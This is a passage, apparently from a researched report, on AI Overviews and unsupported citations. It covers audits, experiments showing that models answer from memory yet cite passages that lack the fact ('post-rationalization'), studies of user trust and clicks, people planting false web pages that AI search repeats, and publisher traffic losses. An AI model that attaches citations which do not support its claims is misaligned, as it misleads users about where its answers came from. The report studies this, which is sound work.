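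Another possibility is that the model read a page that supports the claim, but Google displayed different links. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes logs from the search-enabled Gemini models that Google offers to developers. A typical answer left about three relevant pages uncited. In 34% of answers, the logs listed no pages at all, which suggests the model answered from memory, unless the logs were incomplete. If uncited pages are the main cause in AI Overviews, Google's records of what the model read should contain the facts missing from the cited pages.

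The support may also be elsewhere on the linked page. Oumi's checker had only the linked passages, so it could have missed this support, which could explain much of its 33% rate of unsupported claims. This can't be the only cause, because the other two audits used whole pages and still found unsupported claims.

Sometimes an overview combines sources or draws an inference, and a strict checker rejects the result. If this were a common cause, a person would accept many of the rejected claims. In the trending-search audit, claims that readers could only infer were less than half as common as unsupported ones, so inference alone would not account for most failures there.

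Finally, the page may have changed. Xu and colleagues found that 76.9% of claims in overviews about jobs and education were supported, rising to 87.7% when they left out searches on fast-changing matters such as school closings, which school districts update by the minute in bad weather. Some numbers, such as temperatures from a weather feed, may never have come from the linked page. Neither problem should have affected Oumi's audit much, because SimpleQA's answers are fixed and Oumi excluded overviews whose linked passages had disappeared.

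### Accuracy and support in health answers

Agnoli and colleagues tested whether better-supported overviews gave better health advice. They had GPT-4.1 grade each overview against criteria physicians had written for the question. An overview might gain points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, or lose points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one.

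They then compared each overview's score for accuracy and completeness with the share of its cited statements that had support. The rank correlation, which can run from −1 to 1, was 0.01, so there was essentially no relationship. For single questions of 44 words or fewer, it was 0.06, statistically detectable but very weak. The 320 overviews without citations earned an average of 40.4% of the available points and the 3,140 with citations earned 39.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

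Agnoli and colleagues suggest three explanations. The web pages may be out of date or lack the advice that physicians agree on, Gemini may rely mainly on its training, or Google may write the response first and look for matching citations afterwards. A fourth possibility is that Gemini takes good advice from a page that Google doesn't display. All four would produce a weak link between accuracy and visible support, so the correlation can't distinguish between them.

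The correlation might be weak even if Gemini took every sentence from the cited pages. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points that overviews lost, and stated errors for 11%. The support check covered only what the overviews included. An overview that accurately repeated two sentences from a good page could therefore have perfect support and still score badly on accuracy because of what it left out.

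The mix of questions could have raised the average score of uncited overviews relative to cited ones. Uncited overviews were most common for high-risk questions, and overviews for those questions earned the most points, largely because the questions included emergencies in which the main task is to send the person for urgent care. An overview without links may also have drawn on search results that Google did not show.

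HallOumi's mistakes are a smaller concern. On the 100 statements that people also judged, its verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at about 0.63. Errors of that size would shrink a real correlation by roughly a third, but a strong one would still be detectable.

Agnoli and colleagues propose a more direct test, comparing the overviews with Gemini's answers to the same questions without search. If Gemini scored just as well that way, memory would be a more likely explanation.

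### Experiments that alter the documents

Outsiders can change the pages given to models they run themselves, but not the pages that Google gives to Gemini. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe how a model that has already learned that Berlin is the capital of Germany might answer from memory and then cite any document that mentions Berlin, even one about its nightlife. They call this "post-rationalization".

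Researchers tested Command R+, a Cohere model designed to answer from retrieved documents. The model answered questions from five Wikipedia passages and cited them. The researchers then copied a short phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of another passage and ran the model again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had previously ignored it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

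Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test and added a missing control, which measured how often the model would cite the passage without the planted words. For a passage the model had already cited elsewhere in the answer, the control rate is 100%, because the researchers selected passages that had been cited. A high raw rate in that version of the test therefore doesn't show that the planted words had any effect. For a passage the model had not cited, the control rate is zero, so any new citation is an effect of the planted words.

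Khan and Bhuyan tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller open model. When asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, it named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead. Across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, planted words made the model cite a passage it had not cited before in 9% to 15% of cases. With web pages, the rate was 3%.

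A few matching words can therefore be enough to move a citation. But this doesn't prove that the answer came from memory, since the article about Ledger was still available and may have supplied it. Khan and Bhuyan also acknowledge that the model may simply have followed its instruction to cite passages that contained its answer, since the planted words were in the cartoon passage.

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested more directly whether models answer from memory, by changing the facts. In the lighthouse example, this would mean replacing 1871 with a false year, such as 1899, in every retrieved passage and title, and then asking the question again. A model that answers 1899 has used the passages, and one that still answers 1871 has relied on memory.

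They ran 800 questions on each of six open models. Among the cases they could classify, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3% for the largest, and was 15.7% for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The four largest models attached citations to 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, even though none of the passages still contained the answer. This reproduces the pattern Oumi counted, in which a correct answer carries a citation that does not support it.

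Models answered from memory more often when the false fact was less plausible. When Abbas and colleagues moved dates by two to five years, the two models they tested answered from memory in 4.6% and 8.5% of cases. When the dates were moved by 120 to 200 years, the rates were 16.3% and 17.6%. Most real web pages don't contain planted errors, so none of these percentages can be used as the rate for ordinary searches.

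A model may also follow the page even when it can answer correctly without it. For 220 of the claims in the test, the seven-billion-parameter Qwen model could give the original answer without any passages, but it still followed the altered passages for 191 of them.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the parts that control citations. They asked each question twice, once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal activity from one run into the other. The model's decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. When they strengthened the parts involved, the model restored more than 90% of its missing citations, with almost no effect on its answers. This suggests that a model can choose its citations partly separately from its answer, although van Dort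 and Heuss did not trace how it produced the answer itself.

A system that matched names in this way would often cite a page about the right subject that lacks the specific fact. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found a similar pattern in longer research reports by current AI models. For Gemini 3 Flash, 95% of links worked and 83% led to relevant content, but its score for factual support was 45%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 49%.

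None of these experiments tested AI Overviews. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, came closer to everyday products by sending questions about American home internet providers to ChatGPT and Gemini through their developer services. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved, but 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. A chatbot can evidently retrieve real pages and still answer partly from memory. But this result concerns ChatGPT, and even Gemini with search is a different product from AI Overviews.

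### Do reasoning models invent more?

Webb tentatively links the rise in ungrounded answers under Gemini 3 to a reported weakness of "thinking" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering.

This can explain the rise only if the model in Oumi's October round reasoned less than the one in February, which is uncertain. Aleyda Solis' *Google AI Mode's Query Fan-Out Technique*, a blog post on search marketing, reports that Google began moving AI Overviews to a custom version of Gemini 2.5 in May 2025. Google had introduced Gemini 2.5 as a thinking model too. If AI Overviews still used a version of it that October, both rounds may have tested reasoning models. Webb does not say how much reasoning either model did.

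Some indirect evidence comes from Khan and Bhuyan, who also tested three search agents that other researchers had built from the same Qwen model. Those researchers trained the agents by rewarding correct final answers, a method that developers also use for many reasoning models. On the planted-words test, two of the agents did about as well as the original model. The third, R-Search, did slightly worse on all four sets of questions, but the difference was statistically significant on only one set, where it was 3 percentage points.

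The study was large enough to reliably detect a change of about 7 points, so a rise as large as the one Oumi found would almost certainly have shown up. However, Khan and Bhuyan measured whether citations followed planted words, not how many unsupported claims the models made. They also gave every model the same five passages and switched off the agents' own searches. Their result is evidence that this kind of training doesn't generally make citations much worse, but it can't rule out such an effect in Gemini 3.

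Another possible explanation is that Gemini 3 learned more facts in training than its predecessor. It could then have answered more questions correctly while relying less on the retrieved pages, which would produce both changes that Oumi found. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, larger Qwen models tended to answer from memory more often. This explanation is speculative, because the largest model they tested was probably far smaller than Gemini 3, and the differences between the three largest Qwen models were uncertain.

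### What Google would have to disclose

Google could settle much of this by releasing records for a random sample of overviews, along with the results of a few tests.

| Record or test | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The text of every page and snippet the model received | Whether hidden pages, other parts of the linked pages or earlier versions of them supported the claim |
| Data from weather feeds and similar sources | Whether a figure came from a source without a link |
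| The draft before and after Google looked for supporting pages | Whether the text came first, and whether the pages changed it |
| The links that Google considered but did not display | Whether Google left out a link that supported the claim |
| Answers to the same questions without search, and with altered pages | How far the model relied on memory |
| Both Gemini versions' answers from the same pages, with more and less reasoning | Whether reasoning increased the number of unsupported claims |

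Strauss and colleagues recommend that AI companies publish a standard record of each search, including the queries, the pages retrieved, their ranking and the final citations. They point out that software for recording this already exists. Xu and colleagues call for access to Google's system that would allow audits, or for formal data-sharing agreements with independent researchers.

Search records alone would not show whether the model answered from memory. If a retrieved page gives 1871 as the opening year and Gemini also learned that date in training, the record shows only that the page was available. Abbas and colleagues tried to detect answers from memory using the probabilities that a model assigns to its words, which Google would also have to disclose. Even with those probabilities, at most 45% of the answers they flagged had come from memory. Google would therefore need to run the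 altered-page test on AI Overviews or let outside researchers run it.

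## What users do with citations and what checking one can tell them

Users can discover that a citation fails to support an AI Overview only by opening the linked page and reading it, and few do. According to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), people clicked a link inside the overview in 1% of visits to results pages with an overview.

### How often people open the links

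Pew, an American research organisation, used browsing records from 900 US adults who had agreed to install a tracking app. The records included the address of every page they visited in March 2025. In April, Pew reran their Google searches, saved up to three links from each overview, and checked whether the next page each person visited was one of those links. About 18% of the searches produced an overview. On results pages with an overview, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits and ended their browsing session in 26%.

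The true rate may be higher than 1%. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which describes the same data, explains that Google displayed at most three sources on a desktop screen unless the user asked for more. If someone expanded the list and opened a fourth source, Pew recorded that the person had left Google for a different site. The same error could occur if the overview's links changed between March and April, which must have happened often, because Google's choice of sources varies even between simultaneous searches. But Pew also credited the overview with clicks on any page that appeared in both the overview and the ordinary results, which would tend to raise the measured rate.

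*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a newer measurement, from a field experiment with 1,065 American desktop users who installed a Chrome extension in January 2026 and kept it for up to two weeks. In the group that used Google as normal, 72% of searches with an overview ended without a click to any outside website, so the user did not check the overview against any page opened from that search.

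In a later article on the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews drew about 8% of all clicks, but they don't specify which clicks they counted. Users averaged 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search with an overview. If the 8% is a share of those clicks, people opened a cited page about 3 times per 100 overviews. If it is a share of outside clicks from all searches, with or without an overview, they did so about 10 times per 100.

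A usability study covered by The Decoder found a click rate for links inside overviews of 7.4% on desktop computers and 19% on phones. These studies counted different things, so the higher figures don't mean people have started to check more often. All of them predate Google's 6 May 2026 announcement, reported by Practical Ecommerce, that it would add links to overviews and show the name and title of each linked source. People may now learn something about a source without opening it.

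Clicks are also an imperfect measure of how often people check sources. Someone may open a page to get the whole recipe, and someone who opens nothing may already know the answer or not care much about it. Still, people click on a cited source in only a few per cent of cases, so they cannot be verifying many overviews through the links.

### Experiments on citations and trust

Links may influence people who never open them. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 303 participants, who each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants saw relevant citations, which the software found by searching Google for the finished answer. Others saw random citations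 taken from earlier participants' questions. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for those with one and 8.17 for those with five. The difference between one and five citations was not statistically significant. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, Ding and colleagues estimate that relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that trust was 0.27 points lower with random citations than with relevant ones.

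They conclude that even random citations increase trust, but their data give only weak support for this. The difference between the two estimates (0.39 − 0.27) gives random citations an advantage of about 0.13 points over no citations, calculated before rounding. With around 870 ratings of randomly cited answers and 1,064 of uncited ones, chance alone could easily produce a gap of that size. The experiment provides better evidence that people trust an answer less when its citations are irrelevant.

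Ding and colleagues also recorded when participants moved the mouse over a citation, which displayed the web address. Participants did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%), and 42% of participants did it at least once. Answers with random citations that a participant had inspected scored 7.55, which is not statistically different from the score for answers without citations. Inspecting the citation may have removed its benefit, or the participants who checked may have been more suspicious from the start. Participants who had inspected a random citation still rated the chatbot's next few answers about as highly as before.

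The links in an AI Overview usually lead to a page on the right subject, so a user would have to read the page to notice that a fact is missing. A random web address is easy to recognise as irrelevant.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a larger experiment with real answers from Google. In March and April 2024, they showed 4,927 American adults nine questions on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines, together with answers from Google's Search Generative Experience, as AI Overviews were then called. One group of 814 people saw the answers without links, and another of 785 saw them with links. Each person rated every answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The study measured trust as the average of these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7.

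Links raised trust by 0.09 points, a small but statistically significant effect. Li and Aral also tested bad links. For seven of the nine questions, they prepared a second version of the answer with one link changed. The new link was broken in five of these answers and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant in the group with links saw three of the altered answers. The bad links lowered trust by only 0.02 points, which chance could explain, even though the researchers had warned everyone at the start that some information might be fictitious. Participants spent about six seconds longer on each answer when it had links, but Li and Aral found no evidence that they noticed the bad ones.

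The result is more certain for broken links than for irrelevant ones, which are closer to the problem Oumi found. The estimate for irrelevant links is based on only two questions, and the effect could be anywhere from a loss of 0.14 points to a gain of 0.12, so an irrelevant link could cancel the whole benefit of having links.

The remaining two answers needed no alteration because Google's own sources already did not support them. One recommended a ten-yearly vaccine booster only for people aged 19 to 26, but the cited article recommended it for a much wider age range. The other, about how governments fight inflation, recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which fight *deflation*, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". People who saw a link to that article still trusted the mistaken answer significantly more than people who saw no link. Links significantly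 increased trust on only two other questions.

Readers did respond to explicit warnings. For another group, Li and Aral removed the links and highlighted sentences in green or orange. Green meant that Google Search had found similar content, and orange meant that it had found nothing relevant or content that might contradict the sentence. Answers with only orange highlighting scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours, a far larger drop than any bad link caused.

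Wording can also affect whether people check an answer. In an experiment that Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon described to Ortiz, people saw trivia questions with only the opening words of an AI model's reply. When those words expressed certainty, nearly 90% relied on the reply. When they expressed doubt, about 90% chose to look up the answer themselves. An overview that presents sourced and unsourced claims in the same assured tone doesn't prompt readers to check the unsourced ones.

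### What a failed check is worth

Few people compare every claim in an overview with the linked passages. If a user does and finds one claim without support, how likely is it that the overview's answer to the question is wrong?

Webb's February counts for the audit are 630 correct overviews with full support, 842 correct ones with an unsupported claim, and 137 wrong ones. Webb does not report how many of the wrong ones had an unsupported claim, so that number, *u*, could be anything from 0 to 137.

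Before any check, 91.5% of the answers were correct. The odds that an overview's answer is correct are 842 to *u* if it fails the check and 630 to 137 − *u* if it passes.

| Wrong overviews with an unsupported claim (*u*) | Correct, if the check fails | Correct, if the check succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 82% |
| 78 | 91.5% | 91.5% |
| 100 | 89% | 94% |
| 137 | 86% | 100% |

The bottom row is the most favourable case for checking, because every wrong overview would fail the check. Even then, an overview with an unsupported claim would give the right answer 86% of the time. A user who rejected every such overview would discard 842 right answers to avoid 137 wrong ones, or about six for each mistake avoided. With any smaller value of *u*, the user would discard even more right answers for each mistake avoided.

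If *u*, the number of wrong overviews that fail the check, were 78, correct and wrong overviews would fail equally often and the check would tell the user nothing. If *u* were lower, a failed check would make an answer slightly more likely to be correct. Such a low number seems unlikely, because the sources supported only about half of the claims in wrong overviews, compared with more than two-thirds in correct ones. The wrong overviews had nearly three claims each, so if unsupported claims were spread among them at random, *u* would be about 118. Unsupported claims tend to cluster, which would lower *u*, so about 100 is a reasonable guess. On that guess, a user who reads several web pages to check an answer learns little, because a failed check lowers the chance that the answer is correct only from 91.5% to 89%, and a successful one raises it only to 94%.

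The check reveals so little because most correct overviews fail it too. In general,

odds after a failed check = odds before × (share of correct overviews that fail) / (share of wrong overviews that fail)

In Oumi's audit, 57% of correct overviews failed the citation check. If every wrong overview also failed, a failed check would multiply the odds that an answer is correct by 0.57. On a subject where Google's answers are right only half the time, a failed check would lower the chance that an answer is correct from 50% to 36%. Checking every claim is therefore more useful where errors are common, but more than a third of the rejected answers would still be correct.

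These figures apply to checks that follow Oumi's rules. A person who reads the whole page will notice support that HallOumi++ could not find in the linked passages, so fewer correct overviews will fail, and a failure should be stronger evidence that the overview is wrong. A person can also tell whether a page omits a fact or contradicts it, while Oumi's totals do not separate the two. The page that listed Yo-Yo Ma among the inductees of the Classical Music Hall of Fame was strong evidence against the overview that denied he had been inducted, but a concert review that never mentioned the Hall of Fame would have been hardly any evidence.

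### The claim that answers the question

Most users want to know whether the linked page confirms the answer to the one question they asked, not whether it supports the whole overview. In the earlier example of the Aldmere lighthouse, only the date of the last keeper's departure lacked support. Someone who wanted the opening year could have confirmed it with one click, but under Oumi's rule this overview is still among the 842.

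Other overviews in that group may have had no source for the answer itself. For users, the number of these overviews is the most important figure missing from the audit. Webb's account does not separate the two kinds, so the number could be anywhere from 0 to 842, or 0% to 57% of the correct overviews.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the links supported the claim that answers the question in 80% of the correct overviews but only 30% of the wrong ones. Then 294 correct answers and 96 wrong ones would fail a check of that claim. Answers that passed would be right 97% of the time, compared with 75% for those that failed. Under these assumptions, a user would learn considerably more from checking that one claim than from checking all of them.

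There is some reason to expect a gap of this kind, because a reliable page about the lighthouse will often give the true opening year and rarely any particular false one. The size of the gap depends on how often Google cites pages with mistakes and how often it cites pages that don't give the year.

Oumi could probably work out the real figures from data it already has. HallOumi++ gave a verdict on each sentence, and SimpleQA supplies the reference answer. Oumi would need to find the sentence in each overview that gives the reference answer, or a different answer if the overview is wrong, and report the verdict on that sentence.

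### When the source backs a false answer

If 100 of the 137 wrong overviews had an unsupported claim, the other 37 had support for everything they said, including the wrong answer. In some of those, SimpleQA's reference answer may be at fault. In others, the cited page may have been wrong or about something slightly different, like the article on deflation. A user who follows the link in such a case will become more confident of a wrong answer.

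People can also create such pages on purpose. Lily Ray, who works on AI search at the marketing agency Amsive, told The New York Times that anyone who wants to be known as a leading expert only has to write a blog post saying so. According to the Miami Herald text, Thomas Germain of the BBC was testing Ray's idea when he wrote a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating title. Anyone who opened his post would have found the same claim that Google's answer made.

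Google's spokesperson, Ned Adriance, replied that the company's protections block the overwhelming majority of spam and that most of these examples are "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". His point about unrealistic searches is fair for competitive eating among journalists, but it is less reassuring when the search is about a small company or a little-known person, whose own website may be the main source of information about them.

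*How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral* (Elliott, 2026) describes such a case. Elliott, a reporter at the non-profit newsroom ProPublica, was about to publish an investigation of a Texas oil refinery start-up. The lawsuits, property records and company filings that Elliott had spent weeks examining suggested that the start-up's chief executive was struggling to raise money for a single project. Elliott then looked up another company the executive had incorporated, Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals. According to its website, the company had more than 850 employees and could store 28 million barrels of oil at six hubs around the world.

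Elliott briefly thought that he and his colleagues had missed a major business, but they could find no trace online of the company's supposed chief executive or chief technology officer. Its listed phone numbers were also those of a baklava caterer in Houston, a taxi service near Dallas and a gynaecologist's office. The company was legally real, but Elliott calls its website fictional and describes the episode as an "AI-fueled feedback loop" between that website and Google's unreliable answers.

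A user who checked the company's website for the claim about its 850 employees would have found it there. The company register would have confirmed that the business existed, but not how large it was. Information that the website's author did not control, such as the other owners of the phone numbers, showed that the site was misleading.

Oumi's audit provides little evidence of how common this is, because a question about an invented company would be unlikely to pass OpenAI's checks on SimpleQA's questions.

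### Advice to users

Below each overview, Google prints the line "AI can make mistakes, so double-check responses." The click figures suggest that few people do so by opening the links. Li and Aral showed one group a longer notice, adapted from Google's description of the feature, covering its strengths and known limitations. The notice had no measurable effect on the group's trust in the answers. Li and Aral did not test the one-line warning, but a shorter notice in small print seems unlikely to do better.

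The experts Ortiz interviewed disagreed over who is at fault. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology argued that a small disclaimer does not absolve a company that puts its AI answer first on the page. Olivier Toubia, a professor at Columbia Business School, pointed out that the companies already tell people to check, and said that "the problem also comes from the users". He sees "a dose of wishful thinking" in people who know that some answers are wrong but assume that theirs is right.

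Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, thinks users have no way to follow Google's advice. "How can you check?" he asked The New York Times. His objection is strong when the claim that answers the user's question has no source, because the user must then start a new search. If only a background detail lacks support, the user can still confirm the answer through the links.

Pratik Verma, chief executive of the AI company Okahu, told the New York Times that people should never rely on a single source: "Always compare what you get with another source." Comparing sources is better than only checking the links, because a second source can expose a false claim that the first one supports. But the second source must be independent, since two travel blogs that copied the same misprint would both repeat the error. Repeating the search or asking another chatbot is also a weak test, because both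 may draw on the same pages.

Agnoli and colleagues want people to learn to check health overviews against their sources, and suggest it may be prudent to hide or ignore the overviews until Google improves them. Their results support caution more strongly than they support checking links. For 2,065 of the questions, physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that a good answer should avoid, and 22% of the overviews made such a claim. But better-supported overviews were no more accurate than others, and a user who checks only the sentences in an overview will not notice what it leaves out.

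A careful user can start by choosing the claim that matters. Someone who wants to know when the Aldmere lighthouse opened needs to check the year, 1871, but not the height of the tower. The user can then open the nearest link and search the whole page for "1871", because the date may be outside the passage where the browser lands. The surrounding text should make clear that the date refers to this lighthouse, and to its opening rather than the start of construction. For medical advice, the user can similarly check whether the page recommends the treatment for everyone or only for certain patients.

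If the page gives 1871, it supports the claim. If it gives no date, the answer is still probably right, based on Oumi's figures, but the user has not confirmed it. If it gives another date, one of the two is wrong and the user should not rely on either yet.

The last step is to find a source with independent evidence of the fact. For the lighthouse, this might be the harbour authority's records or a newspaper from 1871. For the Bob Marley Museum, it was the *Daily Gleaner*'s report from the day after the opening.

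The ordinary results below the overview are a convenient way to check its answer. In the health study, 56% of the top five results were pages the overview had not cited, and they included more government health services and academic medical centres than the overview's own sources did. Reading one or two of them takes a few minutes, which is worthwhile for the dose of a medicine but not for a trivia question.

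## What unsupported citations mean for the publishers cited

When an overview links a claim to a page that does not contain it, it can harm the publisher as well as the reader. Suppose an overview says that the last keeper of the Aldmere lighthouse left in 1984 after a quarrel, and links to a local history society's page that gives only the date the lighthouse opened. A local newspaper reported the keeper's departure, but the overview does not link to that report.

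The history society appears to be the source of a story it never told, and the newspaper that reported the story gets no link. A reader who opens the society's page to confirm the story finds nothing about a keeper and may blame the society.

Any of these can happen without the others. If nobody opens the link, no reader tries and fails to verify the story, but the society's name still appears beside it. If the date is six paragraphs down the society's page, the society is credited fairly, but a hurried reader may still leave without finding the date.

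### How much of this anyone has measured

Oumi's audit did not directly measure any of the three. A publisher has the most reason to object when an overview contradicts its page, but Oumi's totals do not show those cases separately.

Xu and colleagues come closest to measuring false credit in AI Overviews. They found 2,609 claims that a cited page contradicted, about one for every three overviews they checked. Their check could not detect when a supported claim linked to the wrong page, but the one in the health study by Agnoli and colleagues could.

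Neither audit shows whether unsupported citations hurt the reputations of the publishers cited. Finding out would require asking readers who they think made the claim and whether they trust the cited publisher less afterwards. The experiments on citations and trust described earlier measured trust in the answer, not in the linked website.

Missing credit is harder to measure, because only Google knows which pages its model read. An outsider could find a page that contains an unsupported claim from an AI Overview, but that would not prove Google had used the page. Strauss and colleagues found relevant pages going uncited in developer logs, but the logs were for a different Gemini product.

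Nobody has counted how often readers open a cited page to confirm a claim and fail to find support for it, but a rough estimate is 1 to 3 times per 100 overviews. People open a cited page between 3 and 10 times per 100 overviews, depending on how one reads Agarwal and Sen's click figures. The estimate assumes that every visitor wants to confirm one claim and that a third of those claims lack support in the linked passage, as in Oumi's audit. The real number is probably lower, since many people click for other reasons and some will find the fact further down the page.

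### Tests of news attribution

The evidence on misattributed news is more direct, but it comes from tests of other products. In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools, including Google's Gemini but not AI Overviews. The *Columbia Journalism Review* published the results in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

The researchers took an excerpt from each of ten articles by each of 20 news publishers, choosing excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article among its first three results. They gave every excerpt to every tool, 1,600 queries in all, and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

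The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. DeepSeek named the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. Each such mistake credits one publisher with another's work. The tools' answers also rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled a lack of confidence only 15 times.

Some tools identified an article but didn't link to the publisher's own copy. Perplexity Pro linked to syndicated copies for three of the ten *Texas Tribune* excerpts, although Perplexity had a partnership with the *Tribune*. *USA Today* had blocked the crawler that collects web pages for ChatGPT, but ChatGPT cited a copy of a *USA Today* article on Yahoo News. The *San Francisco Chronicle*'s owner had a content deal with OpenAI, yet ChatGPT identified only one of the paper's ten excerpts and gave no link for it.

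These error rates don't carry over to AI Overviews. In the Tow Center's test, the user supplied the text and the tool had to name its source, whereas Google's system writes the text itself and attaches links to it. Invented or broken addresses also seem to be rare in overviews. More than half of Gemini's responses in the test contained them, but Xu and colleagues captured text from more than 99% of the cited pages they tried to download. AI search has also improved a great deal since early 2025, as Mark Howard, *Time*'s chief operating officer, expected when he told CJR, "Today is the worst that the product will ever be."

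A larger study from October 2025 tested conditions closer to ordinary use. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters rate about 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attribution, in 31% of the answers, and Gemini had the most. This study left out AI Overviews too, and the journalists worked for organisations with a stake in the result. But they were well placed to notice when an assistant attributed something to their own newsroom that it had not reported.

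The risk for a news publisher is that its name makes other people's mistakes more believable. The BBC argued in an earlier report, quoted by CJR, that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand like the BBC, even if the answer is wrong. Li and Aral's experiment gives this some support, since links slightly raised trust in Google's answers and bad links did little to lower it.

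### How many visits publishers lose

Publishers lose visits to AI Overviews whether or not the citations are accurate. The best evidence is a field experiment by Agarwal and Sen, in which a browser extension secretly removed the overviews for 374 people, so that the ordinary results moved up, and left Google unchanged for 396 others. More than 95% of participants noticed no change to the page or were unsure.

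On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 times for people whose overview the extension had removed. On searches without an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the overview caused the difference. A revised version of the paper puts the reduction at 39.8%. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates that version to June 2026.

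The loss of clicks came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of overviews appeared. When an overview appeared there, clicks fell from 0.60 to 0.32 per search. Overviews lower down made no difference. But Google may place overviews lower for different kinds of questions, so moving every overview down the page would not necessarily bring the clicks back.

The 38% applies only to searches with an overview, which made up about 42% of the total. Across all searches, the control group's figures give

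0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 ≈ 0.525

clicks per search. Replacing 0.38 with 0.61 gives 0.622, so overviews cost websites about 16% of their clicks from Google. This estimate covers only desktop users, and the share will rise if Google shows overviews more often.

In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) estimate a similar loss for Wikipedia, about 15% of daily views. They compared 52,262 English articles with versions of the same articles in four other languages, before and after Google began testing overviews in the United States in March 2024. The comparison ends in August, when Google first launched the feature in the main countries where people speak those languages. The loss was largest for articles on culture and much smaller for those on science and technology, perhaps because a short summary more often satisfies someone looking up a film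 than someone trying to understand an equation.

The 15% depends on an assumption that their own averages make easy to see.

| Wikipedia edition | Daily views per article before | Daily views per article after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,458 | 1,216 | −17% |
| Japanese | 262 | 239 | −9% |
| Portuguese | 102 | 92 | −10% |
| Indonesian | 72 | 52 | −27% |
| Hindi | 117 | 72 | −38% |

English articles lost 242 views a day, while articles in the other editions lost about 21 on average. The difference, 221 views, is 15% of what English articles started with. Attributing that whole difference to overviews assumes that an English article would otherwise have lost only 21 views a day, even though English articles started with roughly nine times as many views. The other editions together fell by about 13%. If English articles would have fallen by the same percentage without overviews,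 then overviews account for a loss of only about 4%.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan counted views because a publisher's income depends on the number of visits, and because percentage models can mislead when the groups differ so much in size. They use such models only as robustness checks. Still, 15% looks high. Until mid-May 2024, the feature reached only part of American search traffic, and English Wikipedia also had readers in many countries without it. The experiment is much stronger evidence, and the similarity between 15% and 16% may be a coincidence.

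### Google's account of the traffic

Google disputes that overviews reduce traffic to websites. In August 2025, its head of Search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Search to websites had been fairly stable over the previous year and that the average click had become more valuable, with fewer people quickly returning to the results. According to Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, Google argues more broadly that overviews make searching easier, so people may search more and find useful pages through the links.

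A stable total number of clicks doesn't show what effect overviews have, because the number of searches could be growing at the same time. The experiment compared people with and without overviews over the same weeks, and the two groups made about the same number of searches. Agarwal and Sen also found no difference between the groups in how long people stayed on the websites they visited or how often they left quickly. People who saw overviews didn't rate their search experience more highly either. Two weeks may be too short for habits to change, so Google could still be right that overviews lead people to search more over several years. Google could support its case by publishing click totals for searches with and without overviews.

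### What a lost visit costs

Many of the cited pages depend on visits for their income. Xu and colleagues found advertising on 30,994 of the 61,212 pages that overviews linked to, or 50.6%. This is a minimum, because they did not load pages on Facebook, YouTube and similar sites and counted them as free of ads. Excluding those pages, the share was 59%.

The share varied by subject, from 63% for hobbies and 60% for sport to 28% for health. Publishers in subjects with a low share are still at risk, since sites that sell subscriptions also need visitors. Xu and colleagues did not measure lost income, but they cite publishers who blame overviews for severe losses. The music site Stereogum attributed a 70% fall in advertising revenue to them, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after its traffic fell by 90%. These are extreme cases, and the explanations are the publishers' own. In a survey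 of premium publishers by the trade group Digital Content Next, traffic from Google Search over eight weeks in mid-2025 was down by a median of 10% from a year earlier.

Google's own advertising seems to have suffered less. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful change in clicks on sponsored links, although they could have missed a small one.

### Why better citations would not bring back the visits

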